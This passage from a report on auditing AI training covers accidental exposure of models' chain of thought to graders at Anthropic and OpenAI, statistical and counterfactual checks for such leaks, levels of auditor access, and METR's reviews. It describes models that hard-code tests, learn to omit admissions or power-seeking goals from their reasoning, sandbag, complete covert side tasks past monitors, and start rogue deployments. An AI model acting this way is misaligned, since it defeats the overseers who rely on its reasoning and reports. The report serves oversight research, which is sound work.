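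According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT is short for chain of thought), the cause seems to have been unclear priorities about whether to avoid training against the chain of thought at all. The policy was clear by December 2025. In a revision to the Claude Opus 4.5 system card, which describes the model and its tests, Anthropic (2025) said it had continued its practice of not training on the chain of thought.

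The next model, Opus 4.6, had two separate errors. Redwood Research reports that the first exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. Anthropic disclosed the second, a much larger technical error, in its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026). It gave reward code access to the reasoning in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes of Claude Mythos Preview. In some cases the code included preference models, which score how good an answer seems. The error was confined to operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. It also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, both of which Anthropic had released before reporting it.

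Anthropic's next report, in August, gave figures for more models. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes estimates of 5.1% for Mythos Preview, 0.2% for Opus 4.6, 1.4% for Opus 4.7, 0.27% for Opus 4.8, and 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. These estimates are lower bounds. The new figure for Mythos Preview is lower than the earlier one, possibly because it counts only episodes that Anthropic trained on. Anthropic also admitted that it had believed almost all the leaks were closed before it found more.

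In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had built a system to automatically detect training that rewarded models based on their reasoning. Running it on past training, the company found language-model graders that had read reasoning they were supposed to ignore. Shortly before the disclosure, Redwood Research had praised OpenAI for apparently keeping training pressure off its models' reasoning, which shows how little outsiders can tell from published behaviour. An online summary, *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, lists GPT-5.4 Thinking, several GPT-5 Instant models and some small "mini" models as affected, and GPT-5.5 as unaffected. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes.

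### How many episodes an auditor has to read

The simplest check is to draw random episodes and read exactly what each grader received. Redwood Research thinks that reading 100 would probably have revealed the 8% error, provided that the reader knew to look for exposed reasoning. If a share $p$ of episodes has the fault, the chance that $n$ independent draws include at least one is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

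For $p$ = 8% and $n$ = 100, $P$ is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 99.98%. Setting $P$ to 95% and solving for $n$ gives the sample sizes in the last column.

| Share of episodes exposed | Example | Chance that 100 episodes include one | Sample for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Mythos Preview, first estimate | 99.98% | 36 |
| 2.7% | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 94% | 110 |
| 1.5% | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 78% | 199 |
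| 0.27% | Opus 4.8 | 24% | About 1,100 |
| 0.1% | Anthropic's target | 10% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | Upper limit for the first Opus 4.6 error | 1% | About 30,000 |

The target in the table comes from a news summary by the brokerage Webull, which reported that Anthropic's new controls are meant to keep exposure below 0.1%. To confirm this, an auditor would need to check about 3,000 random episodes and find no exposures. A person could read the 36 episodes in the first row in a day or so, but would need software for the last few rows.

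The formula assumes that each draw is independent. Leaks break this assumption because they usually come from the code of a particular environment, so they tend to affect all of its episodes or none. Suppose a run has 147 environments of equal size, as many as Avalon-M1 had, and 12 of them leak, affecting about 8% of episodes. If the auditor takes 100 episodes from a stretch of the log that happens to cover only five environments, the chance of including a leaky one is about 35%, because the sample amounts to only five independent draws.

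Taking at least one episode from every environment solves this problem. It needs only 147 episodes and finds all 12 faulty environments if they leak every time. It also works for an environment that supplies only 0.01% of all episodes, which a random sample would almost certainly miss. Some leaks may occur only under certain conditions, such as when an attempt runs out of time. If an environment leaks in half of its episodes, there is about a 97% chance that a sample of five will include a leak.

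The auditor should repeat the check whenever the developer changes an environment or a grader, since any change can introduce a leak. Redwood Research also suggests concentrating some effort on the most influential parts of training, such as the end, where the first Opus 4.6 error occurred. To estimate the overall share of exposed episodes, the auditor then has to weight each environment by how often the training software used it.

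For any of this to work, the auditor needs the exact input that the developer's software passed to every grader, not a tidied log, because the fault is in that input. An episode may have several graders, and training puts pressure on the reasoning if even one of them reads it.

### Changing only the reasoning

A reward program can receive the model's reasoning without using it. If it scores only the test results, the same results will get the same score whatever the reasoning says. Redwood Research therefore proposes a counterfactual test that changes only the reasoning in an episode and checks whether the reward changes.

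The hard-coded list function from earlier earned 1.14 under version 7 of the invented reward. Suppose the model wrote in its reasoning that the function would just return "true" for [4, 3]. The language model that grades code quality was supposed to receive only the code. The auditor replaces that statement in the reasoning with a bland remark about searching lists and has the same code graded again.

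| Reasoning in the transcript | Tests passed, $T$ | Quality grade, $Q$ | Bad commands, $E$ | Reward, $T + 0.3Q - 0.1E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits the hard-coding | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Bland remark | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.14 |

Here the model would earn 0.15 more for hiding the same misconduct. If the grader saw only the code, the two rewards would be equal, apart from any randomness in the grading.

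For a grader that is an ordinary program with no randomness, any difference proves that the reasoning matters. With a language-model grader, whose grades vary, the auditor has to grade each version several times. If single grades vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the auditor grades each version $K$ times, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

$$\text{SE} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{K}}$$

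With $\sigma$ = 0.1 and $K$ = 10, this is about 0.045. In one episode, a shift of 0.5 in the quality grade would be obvious, but a shift of 0.01 would be undetectable. Across 1,000 episodes, the standard error of the average shift falls to about 0.0014, so even 0.01 would be detectable. Averaging works only if the shifts go in the same direction. If the reasoning raises some grades and lowers others, the average can be zero even though the grader is reading the reasoning, so the auditor should also check whether the individual differences vary more than repeated grading can explain.

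Some of the replacement passages should contain statements that a grader might penalize, such as an admission of cheating. A grader may ignore most reasoning and react only to an admission like this, and the test will not detect that if the auditor only swaps one innocuous passage for another.

The test takes little work because nobody has to run the model again. The auditor needs the stored episodes, the original version of each grader and enough computing power to grade the episodes. Redwood Research guesses that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 would have taken a few person-hours, and that setting up a process to catch most faulty environments before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks. Redwood is an outsider to the company whose software it is describing, but even ten times as much work would be small for a developer of this size.

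An automated scan can cover whole training runs, as OpenAI's does. A simple version could search every grader's input for passages copied from the model's reasoning, which would find rare leaks without sampling. It would miss a grader that received a summary of the reasoning, or a program that measured only the reasoning's length, but the counterfactual test could catch both. An auditor could test a developer's scan by planting a few leaks and counting how many it finds. Anthropic did something similar with a different tool, its monitor for misconduct in training. It ran a key component of the monitor on realistic reward hacks, and the component detected about 90% of them often enough to raise a serious alarm.

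### Did the exposure change the model?

Once a developer has found a leak, it needs to know whether the leak taught the model to hide anything. OpenAI investigated this and concluded that the training was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability, meaning how well a reader of the reasoning can tell what the model is doing and why. OpenAI gave an early draft to Redwood Research, which mostly agrees in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Redwood says the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that news of the leak would otherwise have caused it about the risk of deploying these models.

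OpenAI relied mainly on two findings. First, access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grades. Graders that saw the reasoning agreed with graders that didn't about as often as two blind graders with slightly different instructions agreed with each other. Second, a score for monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the score was unaffected, but it didn't repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

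Together these findings make a large effect unlikely. If the graders had routinely punished admissions of cheating, as in the experiment by Baker and colleagues, the grades would have differed noticeably and the score would probably have dropped. Both measurements could have missed a small effect on something rare. Redwood points out that two blind graders with different instructions might disagree 3% of the time, so nobody would notice if seeing the reasoning changed 1% of the grades.

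Redwood describes a scenario that fits all the published evidence. In 0.1% of the affected episodes, the model writes that it wants power for itself, and the grader marks down only those episodes. During training, the model stops writing such things but keeps the goal. The rest of its reasoning is unchanged, so the monitorability score doesn't change.

The share of all episodes involved is 1.5% × 0.1% = 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, or about one in 67,000. Redwood misprints this as 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. An auditor sampling from the whole run would have to read about 200,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing one of them. Sampling only episodes that the affected grader scored would cut this to about 3,000, but the sample should come from early in the run, before the model had learned to keep quiet.

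So small a share might seem harmless. To see why Redwood disagrees, split each reward into the part $V_i$ that the attempt would have earned with its reasoning hidden, and the part $\delta_i$ that the grader added or subtracted because of the reasoning. The training rule pushes each attempt in proportion to

$$R_i-\bar R = (V_i-\bar V) + (\delta_i-\bar\delta)$$

The second bracket is the pressure the leak puts on the reasoning. Redwood estimates that if the spread of $\delta$ is one ten-thousandth of the total spread of rewards, then training on $N$ episodes changes the reasoning about as much as training on $N$/10,000 episodes in which the reasoning alone determined the reward. The basic rule predicts this for small adjustments, and Redwood knows of no strong evidence against it.

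The damage therefore depends on $N$, and OpenAI treats the scale of its training as a trade secret. Redwood's example assumes a run of ten trillion tokens. If the reasoning changed 1% of the affected grader's scores, up to 1.5 billion tokens would have been under pressure. At 50,000 tokens per episode, that is 30,000 episodes, which Redwood thinks plausibly exceeds the training in almost all published research on how quickly monitorability declines. Correcting the multiplication weakens the argument for the specific scenario about power, where the figure would be about 3,000 episodes, but doesn't affect the 1% calculation, since 1.5% × 1% is 1.5 × 10⁻⁴.

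The variant of the training rule that divides by the spread of rewards in each group can amplify small leaks. Suppose four attempts all pass the tests, but the grader takes 0.01 off one because of its reasoning, so the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.99. After the division, the last attempt gets exactly the same push as if it had scored 0. An auditor should ask which version of the rule the developer used and how often attempts in the affected environments were otherwise tied.

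OpenAI also ran experiments on how much training it takes to change various properties of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounds. In all but one, more samples were under pressure than in any affected model, and the reasoning still didn't change in the ways the researchers were looking for. Redwood finds this compelling for the properties OpenAI tested. But a model might learn to omit a rare admission much faster than it learns to sound more confident, so Redwood would like to see experiments on properties such as whether the reasoning includes rare admissions.

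The counterfactual test could settle part of the question. An auditor could insert a statement about wanting power into the reasoning of 1,000 stored episodes and have the affected grader score them with and without it. If the scores didn't change, the grader wouldn't have penalized such statements, and the scenario would be ruled out however large the training run was. If the scores fell, the auditor could search the early episodes to see whether the model had ever written such a statement.

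### How the verdict depends on trust

Redwood considers three ways to treat the information OpenAI left out. If readers assume every gap has an innocent explanation, the company's conclusion looks very reasonable. If they use only the evidence it shared, the case is somewhat weaker, because in several places OpenAI's staff say something is fine without showing why. For example, they told Redwood that the scenario about power was unlikely but they couldn't share the justification. If readers assume the company selected its evidence to reassure them, the case isn't convincing at all.

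An auditor is supposed to make the third assumption unnecessary. Someone who knew the size of the run and had access to the affected episodes and the graders could check OpenAI's private reasons and report whether they are sound. Redwood had only a draft and conversations with staff, although OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publishing.

Redwood estimates perhaps a 3% chance that the training suppressed evidence of bad goals or something similarly worrying. Even if it did, Redwood expects the model's reasoning would usually still reveal an attempt to do serious damage. The main harm would be that the company might have missed a warning about this model and passed the fault on to later ones.

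The evidence about Anthropic's models is less reassuring. In April, the company said it didn't know whether the exposure had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. It also reported results from SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. In runs with long reasoning, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, up from about 0% for earlier models. By August, according to thezvi, Anthropic believed that the exposure had substantially damaged the monitorability of Mythos Preview. But Mythos Preview was also far more capable than its predecessors, so the SHADE-Arena results alone can't show how much of the increase came from the exposure.

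How much such a leak matters also depends on what the developer uses the reasoning for. Redwood notes that Anthropic's risk report relied little on monitorable reasoning, so the leak didn't undermine its main argument. The same leak would be far more serious for a developer whose safety case depended on reading the chain of thought.

### Pressure that bypasses the graders

Even if no grader sees the reasoning, training can still shape it indirectly. Redwood thinks two of these indirect routes may well matter more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI.

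A model trained on older models' transcripts may copy their habits of omission. Anthropic used such transcripts early in the training of Mythos Preview. The older models had themselves learned from earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Anthropic also filtered some of the transcripts with software that could read the reasoning. Such a filter can favour innocent-looking reasoning without computing a reward, so an auditor has to check the filters as well as the graders.

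The other is spillover, which can happen because a model uses the same parameters to write its reasoning and its answers. If training teaches it to avoid certain statements in its answers, it may avoid them in its reasoning too. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Claude models reveal significantly less in their reasoning than OpenAI's models, largely because of effects like this rather than the accidents.

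Fixing environments can also indirectly reward a model for leaving hacks out of its reasoning. Baker and colleagues used their monitor to find hacks and then fixed the environments that allowed them. Hacks that the model mentioned in its reasoning were more likely to be fixed, while those it didn't mention kept earning rewards. The researchers found no evidence that this changed the model, but the incentive exists wherever a developer finds hacks mainly by reading the reasoning. The developer can reduce it by also searching for hacks in other ways, such as rebuilding and running the highest-scoring work.

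## How much access would an auditor need, and what confidence would it give?

Anyone can buy access to a released model and test it, but only the developer can show an auditor what the model's graders received during training. There are several levels of access in between, and the level an auditor needs depends on the claim being checked. Querying the model may be enough to learn whether it ever hard-codes test answers, but the auditor needs the training episodes to learn how often it was rewarded for doing so.

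### What each kind of access adds

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next token. White-box access covers all of the model's weights and internal activity, and lets the auditor train it further. Outside-the-box access covers code, data, documents and the developer's own test results.

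| Access | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Queries only | Show that the model does a particular bad thing |
| Queries with probabilities or reasoning | Measure rare tendencies with fewer samples, and look for reasoning about graders |
| Weights and checkpoints | Find out when a habit appeared, and retrain copies to test their motives |
| The training process, its documents and staff | Check what the developer rewarded, how often, and who knew |

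Casper and colleagues give several reasons why queries are not enough. A model has so many possible inputs that an auditor can try only a tiny fraction and has to guess which ones matter. Such searches often miss backdoors and other rare failures. The auditor also can't separate the model from the filters around it, so the filters can hide the model's faults. And a developer that knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

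They illustrate the advantage of white-box access with a model that might adapt its answers to the user's politics. If the model doesn't adapt, an auditor limited to queries can show this only for the conversations tested. An auditor with white-box access can train a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't tracking the user's politics and so can't adapt to them. An auditor could use the same method to test whether a model distinguishes graded tasks from ordinary ones. Current models suspect tests so often that the classifier would probably succeed, which would leave open whether they behave differently on graded tasks.

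*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any informative audit needs at least query access, because queries provide concrete evidence about the system itself, while a document may describe it wrongly. Queries also work on any model, whatever its design. This position is compatible with that of Casper and colleagues, who want other access in addition to queries.

White-box access has so far helped less in blind tests than this argument suggests. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, several white-box methods looked promising, but the researchers tried them only after the game, when they knew which models were underperforming on purpose. They don't consider the results strong evidence that the methods would have won the game. Tools that read or altered internal activity also did worse than good prompting in the automated searches for planted habits.

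Access to a model's weights also can't replace access to the developer's records. In the comparison by Casper and colleagues, white-box access alone doesn't let an auditor examine the developer's methods, data or source code. An auditor with all of a model's parameters might still not know what reward was used to train it.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and the time allowed for evaluation. It combines these into three levels and matches them to the standards for "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

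- **AL1** gives evaluators queries, including queries to checkpoints and to versions without safety training. They can read the chain of thought, switch safety filters off, and see basic information about training data and internal tests.
- **AL2** adds token probabilities, further training on the evaluators' own data, and a detailed account of how the developer ran its tests.
- **AL3** adds full access to the model's internal activity, a detailed breakdown of the training data, and complete internal reports.

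Evaluators get at least 20 business days at AL1 and AL2, and more at AL3. Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 today. They warn that one kind of access can't replace another. An evaluator with a week won't finish reading hundreds of pages of documents, and even extensive documentation doesn't make a backdoor easy to find with queries.

These access levels are meant for tests of dangerous capabilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, so they are less useful for auditing rewards. The lists of information cover training data, deployment settings, internal tests and safeguards, but not rewards, graders or training episodes. Even with everything in AL3, an auditor could be unable to check a claim that reward hacking accounts for less than 1% of passing episodes.

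### What outsiders can infer about training

Some facts about training leave traces that an outsider can look for. For example, *Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) describes a way to test whether a company has kept a promise not to train on documents that customers upload.

1. The auditor uploads documents that contain a rare marker, and asks questions about them.
2. The auditor's instructions link the marker to an odd style of answer, such as one with a short string of emojis or a made-up signature. The auditor then gives better feedback to answers in that style.
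3. If the company trains on these conversations together with the documents, its reward model learns to prefer the odd style when the marker is present, and some of this preference passes to the language model.
4. After training, the auditor compares how likely the model is to produce the odd string with and without the marker in a new document.

The score for a model is the average difference

$$s = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(m\mid d_{\text{marked}}) - \log p(m\mid d)\right]$$

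where $m$ is the odd string, $d$ is a document, and $d_{\text{marked}}$ is the same document with the marker. To see how well this works, Chen and colleagues trained 100 small models for each of two tasks. Half of them learned from the documents, in breach of the imagined promise, and half did not.

On the question-answering task, the test caught 67% of the violators (interval 33% to 77%) while wrongly flagging 10% of the compliant models. On meeting summaries, it caught 60% of the violators. The signal is weak because only 17% to 23% of the reward model's preference reached the language model. On the first task, the marker made the odd string only about 8% more likely. Planting random text and checking whether the model had memorised it did little better than guessing.

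A result like this can support a suspicion without settling it. If an auditor initially sees a 10% chance that a company is breaking its promise, then with these error rates a positive result raises that to about 43%, and a negative one lowers it to about 4%.

The method also requires the auditor to plant the conversations before training and read token probabilities afterwards. The planted conversations must make up about 1% of the training data left after the company's filtering, and the signal vanishes below 0.1%. That means 310 conversations in a dataset of 31,000, which is feasible, but 100,000 in one of ten million. Chen and colleagues also set their threshold using 50 models that they knew to be compliant, which an auditor of a real service wouldn't have. And the method works only for data that outsiders can contribute, so an auditor can't use it on a developer's private coding environments.

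For tasks that a program can check, *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* tests whether a model was trained on a given prompt. The auditor collects eight answers to the prompt from the released model and eight from its checkpoint from before reinforcement learning. A classifier then uses the rise in success rate and the shift in token probabilities between the two.

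The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that the test ranks a prompt used in training above one that wasn't, so guessing scores 0.5. On mathematics problems, the test scored between 0.71 and 0.84. It did best on prompts that the model was still learning to solve (0.77 to 0.94) and scored close to 0.5 on those the model had mastered. With a threshold that wrongly flags one unused prompt in 1,000, the test identified 7% to 15% of the prompts used in training.

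That is too weak for a single prompt but could be enough for someone who owns many prompts. If a company had trained on a private set of 500 problems, the test should flag roughly 36 to 77 of them, compared with about one if it hadn't. The owner would have to allow for false alarms that cluster on easy problems, which a model may get better at without having trained on them.

This test requires the earlier checkpoint, token probabilities, a program that checks answers, and labelled examples to calibrate the classifier. A classifier built for one training algorithm performed much worse on models trained with another. When another model paraphrased the answers, accuracy fell to between 0.55 and 0.67, so the test is poorly suited to services that return only text. The models in the experiments trained on the same problems up to 60 times, which probably left stronger traces than a run that uses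 each task once or twice.

Both methods can suggest that a developer used certain material, but neither can show what the developer rewarded. An auditor needs the developer's cooperation to find that out.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues start from the confidence readers want and then work out what access an auditor would need to provide it. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) apply to the company as well as to a single model.

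| Level and duration | Main access | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with reasoning and probabilities; some internal documents; key staff | Most of what the company says | Standard tests of one system found no glaring problem |
| AAL-2, months | Some model internals; samples of training logs; records of decisions; interviews across the company | The samples are representative, and the company isn't deceiving the auditor | The company followed its own rules in the areas examined |
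| AAL-3, several years | All models and training data; detailed logs; authority to examine anything | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
| AAL-4, continuous | Tamper-evident records across all computers; several independent teams; inspections at short notice | Nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat | The company complied, even if it was trying hard to cheat |

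The biggest change comes between AAL-2 and AAL-3, because auditors at the lower two levels can find mistakes and carelessness but would probably miss deliberate fraud. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all leading developers and, soon, AAL-2 for the most advanced. They estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year.

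AAL-2 also includes a check that the audited model is the one the public gets. The auditor builds a statistical signature of the model's outputs and compares it with the released product's signature. This check would address the problem with GPT-4, when METR's testers never saw the released version.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 feasible yet. They thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if large investments began soon. They saw three obstacles.

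The hardest thing for an auditor to establish is completeness, because checking the records a company hands over doesn't show that nothing important is missing. Someone can switch off a safety feature in a moment or carry a model's weights out of a building on a USB stick. Compute accounting could partly address this by tracking what all of a company's processors did, so that a large secret training run would show up as missing computing time. Rewards for whistleblowers could help with smaller omissions. Compute accounting would be little help in detecting a bad reward, because a run with a faulty grader uses about as much computing time as one with a sound grader.

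Secrecy is another obstacle, since the evidence that would convince a sceptic is often what the company most needs to protect. The last obstacle is that the auditor has to keep watching, because a small change can invalidate a conclusion almost instantly. Inspectors based at the company could do some of this monitoring, as could one-way data links that send out a few agreed measurements and let nothing back in.

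### One claim at each level

Suppose a developer claims that it computed no reward from its model's chain of thought. The evidence for this claim would differ greatly at each level of access.

At AAL-1, the auditor would have a signed statement and interviews with a few key staff, and could query several checkpoints and measure how monitorable each one is. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of OpenAI's test sets for this, along with code to compute the score. A sharp drop between two checkpoints would be a good reason to ask what happened between them. A steady score would be weak support for the claim, because OpenAI's own score stayed fairly constant while some graders were reading the reasoning.

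The signed statement would be weak evidence too, because staff can sign it in good faith and be wrong. Anthropic had to revise a similar assurance to METR, and Redwood Research points out that the company's later, larger leak went unnoticed for a long time. At this level, the auditor could say only that it knew of nothing that contradicted the claim.

At AAL-2, the auditor could read samples of the training logs. If the logs include the exact input to every grader, this access would be enough to sample every environment, run the counterfactual test on the rewards, and check the developer's own scanner. If these checks found no problems, the auditor could report that, in samples from every environment on the developer's list, no grader had received the model's reasoning. Readers would still have to trust that the list was complete and the logs were genuine.

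For this claim, AAL-2 seems the right goal. As far as anyone knows, all the exposures at Anthropic and OpenAI were accidents, which this kind of sampling is good at finding. It could still miss a leak that happens only in rare circumstances.

At AAL-3, the auditor could scan every grader input from every run and get an alert whenever an engineer changed a grader. If the auditor found a leak, they could judge how much it mattered from the actual scale of the training, which Redwood Research had to guess for OpenAI's models.

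AAL-4 covers the case where a developer lies to the auditor. Such a developer could give its graders the reasoning but remove it from the logged inputs, and a chain of hashes would preserve the false log. To rule this out, the auditor would need hardware that certifies which program ran, and would have to compare that program with the grader code the developer disclosed.

Even a perfect audit of this claim wouldn't cover filters that discard transcripts because of the reasoning in them, since a filter computes no reward. An auditor should therefore agree on the claim's wording before starting, and the wording should preferably cover filters.

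### Developers' objections and possible answers

The most obvious objection to giving auditors access is that it could expose trade secrets. A reward can take months of work, and an auditor who checks several companies might unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors read the most sensitive material at the company's offices or on company-monitored devices. They also propose restricted teams, as in company mergers, where the people who see confidential material take no part in decisions it could improperly influence. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own staff may be the greater risk, since AI companies regularly hire researchers from one another.

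A company can also divide its secrets among several auditors, but this can hide problems with the rewards. For example, if the task is a reasonable request to search a list and the grader rewards passing three tests, one person has to see both to notice that the reward encourages hard-coding.

Another worry is theft of the weights. Developers usually address this by keeping the weights on their own servers and letting the auditor run tests through a controlled interface. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto" white-box access if the auditor can run any analysis but can't copy the parameters. Even then, Charnock and colleagues note, token probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design, and some combinations of internal measurements might allow an auditor to reconstruct the parameters. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure for developers to contest particular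 requests. Auditors could also write their tests on a mock model and submit them to run on the real one.

User privacy matters most when rewards come from real conversations. A secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a processor, can run the auditor's test on the developer's data without revealing either side's secrets to the other. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried this with software called PySyft, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement true without revealing the data behind it, are still too slow for the largest models.

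Brundage and colleagues also suggest having an AI model summarise sensitive records and leave out the confidential details. This could save a lot of reading, but the auditor would then rely on the summaries to include every important problem. To test this, the auditor should plant known faults in the records and count how many appear in the summaries. The auditor should also be wary of a summariser made by the developer of the audited model, since it may share that model's faults.

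The auditor could check some claims, such as the one about the chain of thought, without a summary. Its own leak scanner could run on the developer's servers and return only a count for each environment. The auditor would need to read a few raw examples to confirm that the scanner works, but the rest could stay private.

The last objection is that audits take up staff time. Engineers have to set up accounts, find old logs and explain their code, often just before a release. Charnock and colleagues recommend appointing one person to coordinate the work, and using standard terms so that nobody has to negotiate each audit from scratch. Brundage and colleagues want independent mediators to settle disputes quickly. They also want auditors to count it against a company if it refuses access without a good reason. Otherwise, a company could hide problems by saying it was too busy.

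### When findings expire

Further training limits how long an audit's findings apply to a product. If an auditor establishes that no grader read the reasoning in run 12, that remains true of run 12, but the finding no longer covers all of the product's training once the developer releases a model that has also been through run 13. Any measurement of behaviour, such as how often the model hard-codes answers, applies only to the version tested. Charnock and colleagues note that a model can change substantially even within a 20-day evaluation.

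Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors list the conditions each conclusion depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and that the conclusion lapse automatically when one of them changes. They would match the timing of checks to how fast things change. Auditors would review slow-moving matters, such as who can approve a release, once or twice a year. A training run, release or serious incident would trigger its own review, and software would monitor the fastest-changing settings continuously.

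Nobody has yet agreed on how big a change must be to require a new audit. For a reward-trained model, these events seem serious enough to reopen at least the affected findings:

- The developer resumes reinforcement learning, or trains the model on another model's output.
- An engineer changes a reward, a grader or the software that separates reasoning from answers.
- The developer adds environments or changes how often the model meets them.
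- The released model's statistical signature no longer matches that of the audited one.
- Someone discovers a fault in a past run that the audit missed.

A full audit after every such event would be impossible. Avalon-M1's developers merged 305 fixes over 200 rounds of training, and any of them could have introduced a new leak. Automated checks would have to cover each change as it happens, and people would step in when a check fails or many small changes have added up. If someone discovers an old fault, the auditor has to go back to the stored records and correct the earlier conclusion.

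## What have outside reviewers of AI companies been allowed to see and say?

The AI Assurance Levels describe what auditors could conclude if developers opened their records. So far, outsiders have seen company reports, unreleased models and, after one serious incident, the logs of a company's agents. Most of the detailed public examples come from METR, which has worked with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Its terms have varied by project but usually let the company remove confidential material before publication.

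### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In October 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions the models might take on their own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic shared its draft both with and without the passages it planned to withhold from the public, and answered follow-up questions in writing and in conversation. METR could therefore judge the redactions, which it found justified on balance, and it agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests wouldn't make obvious, though METR considered this unlikely.

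For many claims, METR had to assume that Anthropic was answering in good faith. METR warned that its methods would not work if a developer tried to game the review. Honest mistakes, such as Anthropic's first answer about training pressure on the chain of thought, are also a problem.

The next review, in March 2026, covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR saw the unredacted report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, but it thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results of the alignment tests. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, which suggested they might have missed more. METR's confidence in its conclusion came partly from the model's weeks of public use without a major incident, evidence that an auditor who has to report before release doesn't have.

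In May 2026, METR reviewed a section of another Anthropic report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR concluded that the section did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In its wider argument, Anthropic overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

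METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field. An auditor who was asked whether the report justified its claim would have had to say no, even if it believed the claim.

Readers also could not see much of Anthropic's evidence. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied substantially on non-public tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and the survey. METR had seen some of this material through other projects but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

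For both the March and May reviews, METR published one assessment of the report it originally received and another of a revised version, and it recommends the first. Publishing both lets readers see which problems existed before Anthropic responded. But in all of these reviews METR tested an argument that Anthropic had written, so Anthropic had largely chosen the subject.

### Four companies under one process

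For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR set its own question, asking whether AI agents working inside the participating companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. It also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.
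2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft one week before publication, as a notice and not as a request for approval.

METR concluded that internal AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against the companies' countermeasures. METR writes in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that its deep access let it make a statement about risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. It also thinks periodic reviews of a whole company are much more promising than a review of a single model at its release.

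The companies had no right to approve the report, but any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information. This creates a selection problem, since readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left after receiving a damaging private report.

The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admits that some interesting supporting details were left out without a note. It objected to relatively few redactions because it wanted to keep good relations with the companies. It sometimes omitted unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, although a buyer or regulator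 choosing between developers would want them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

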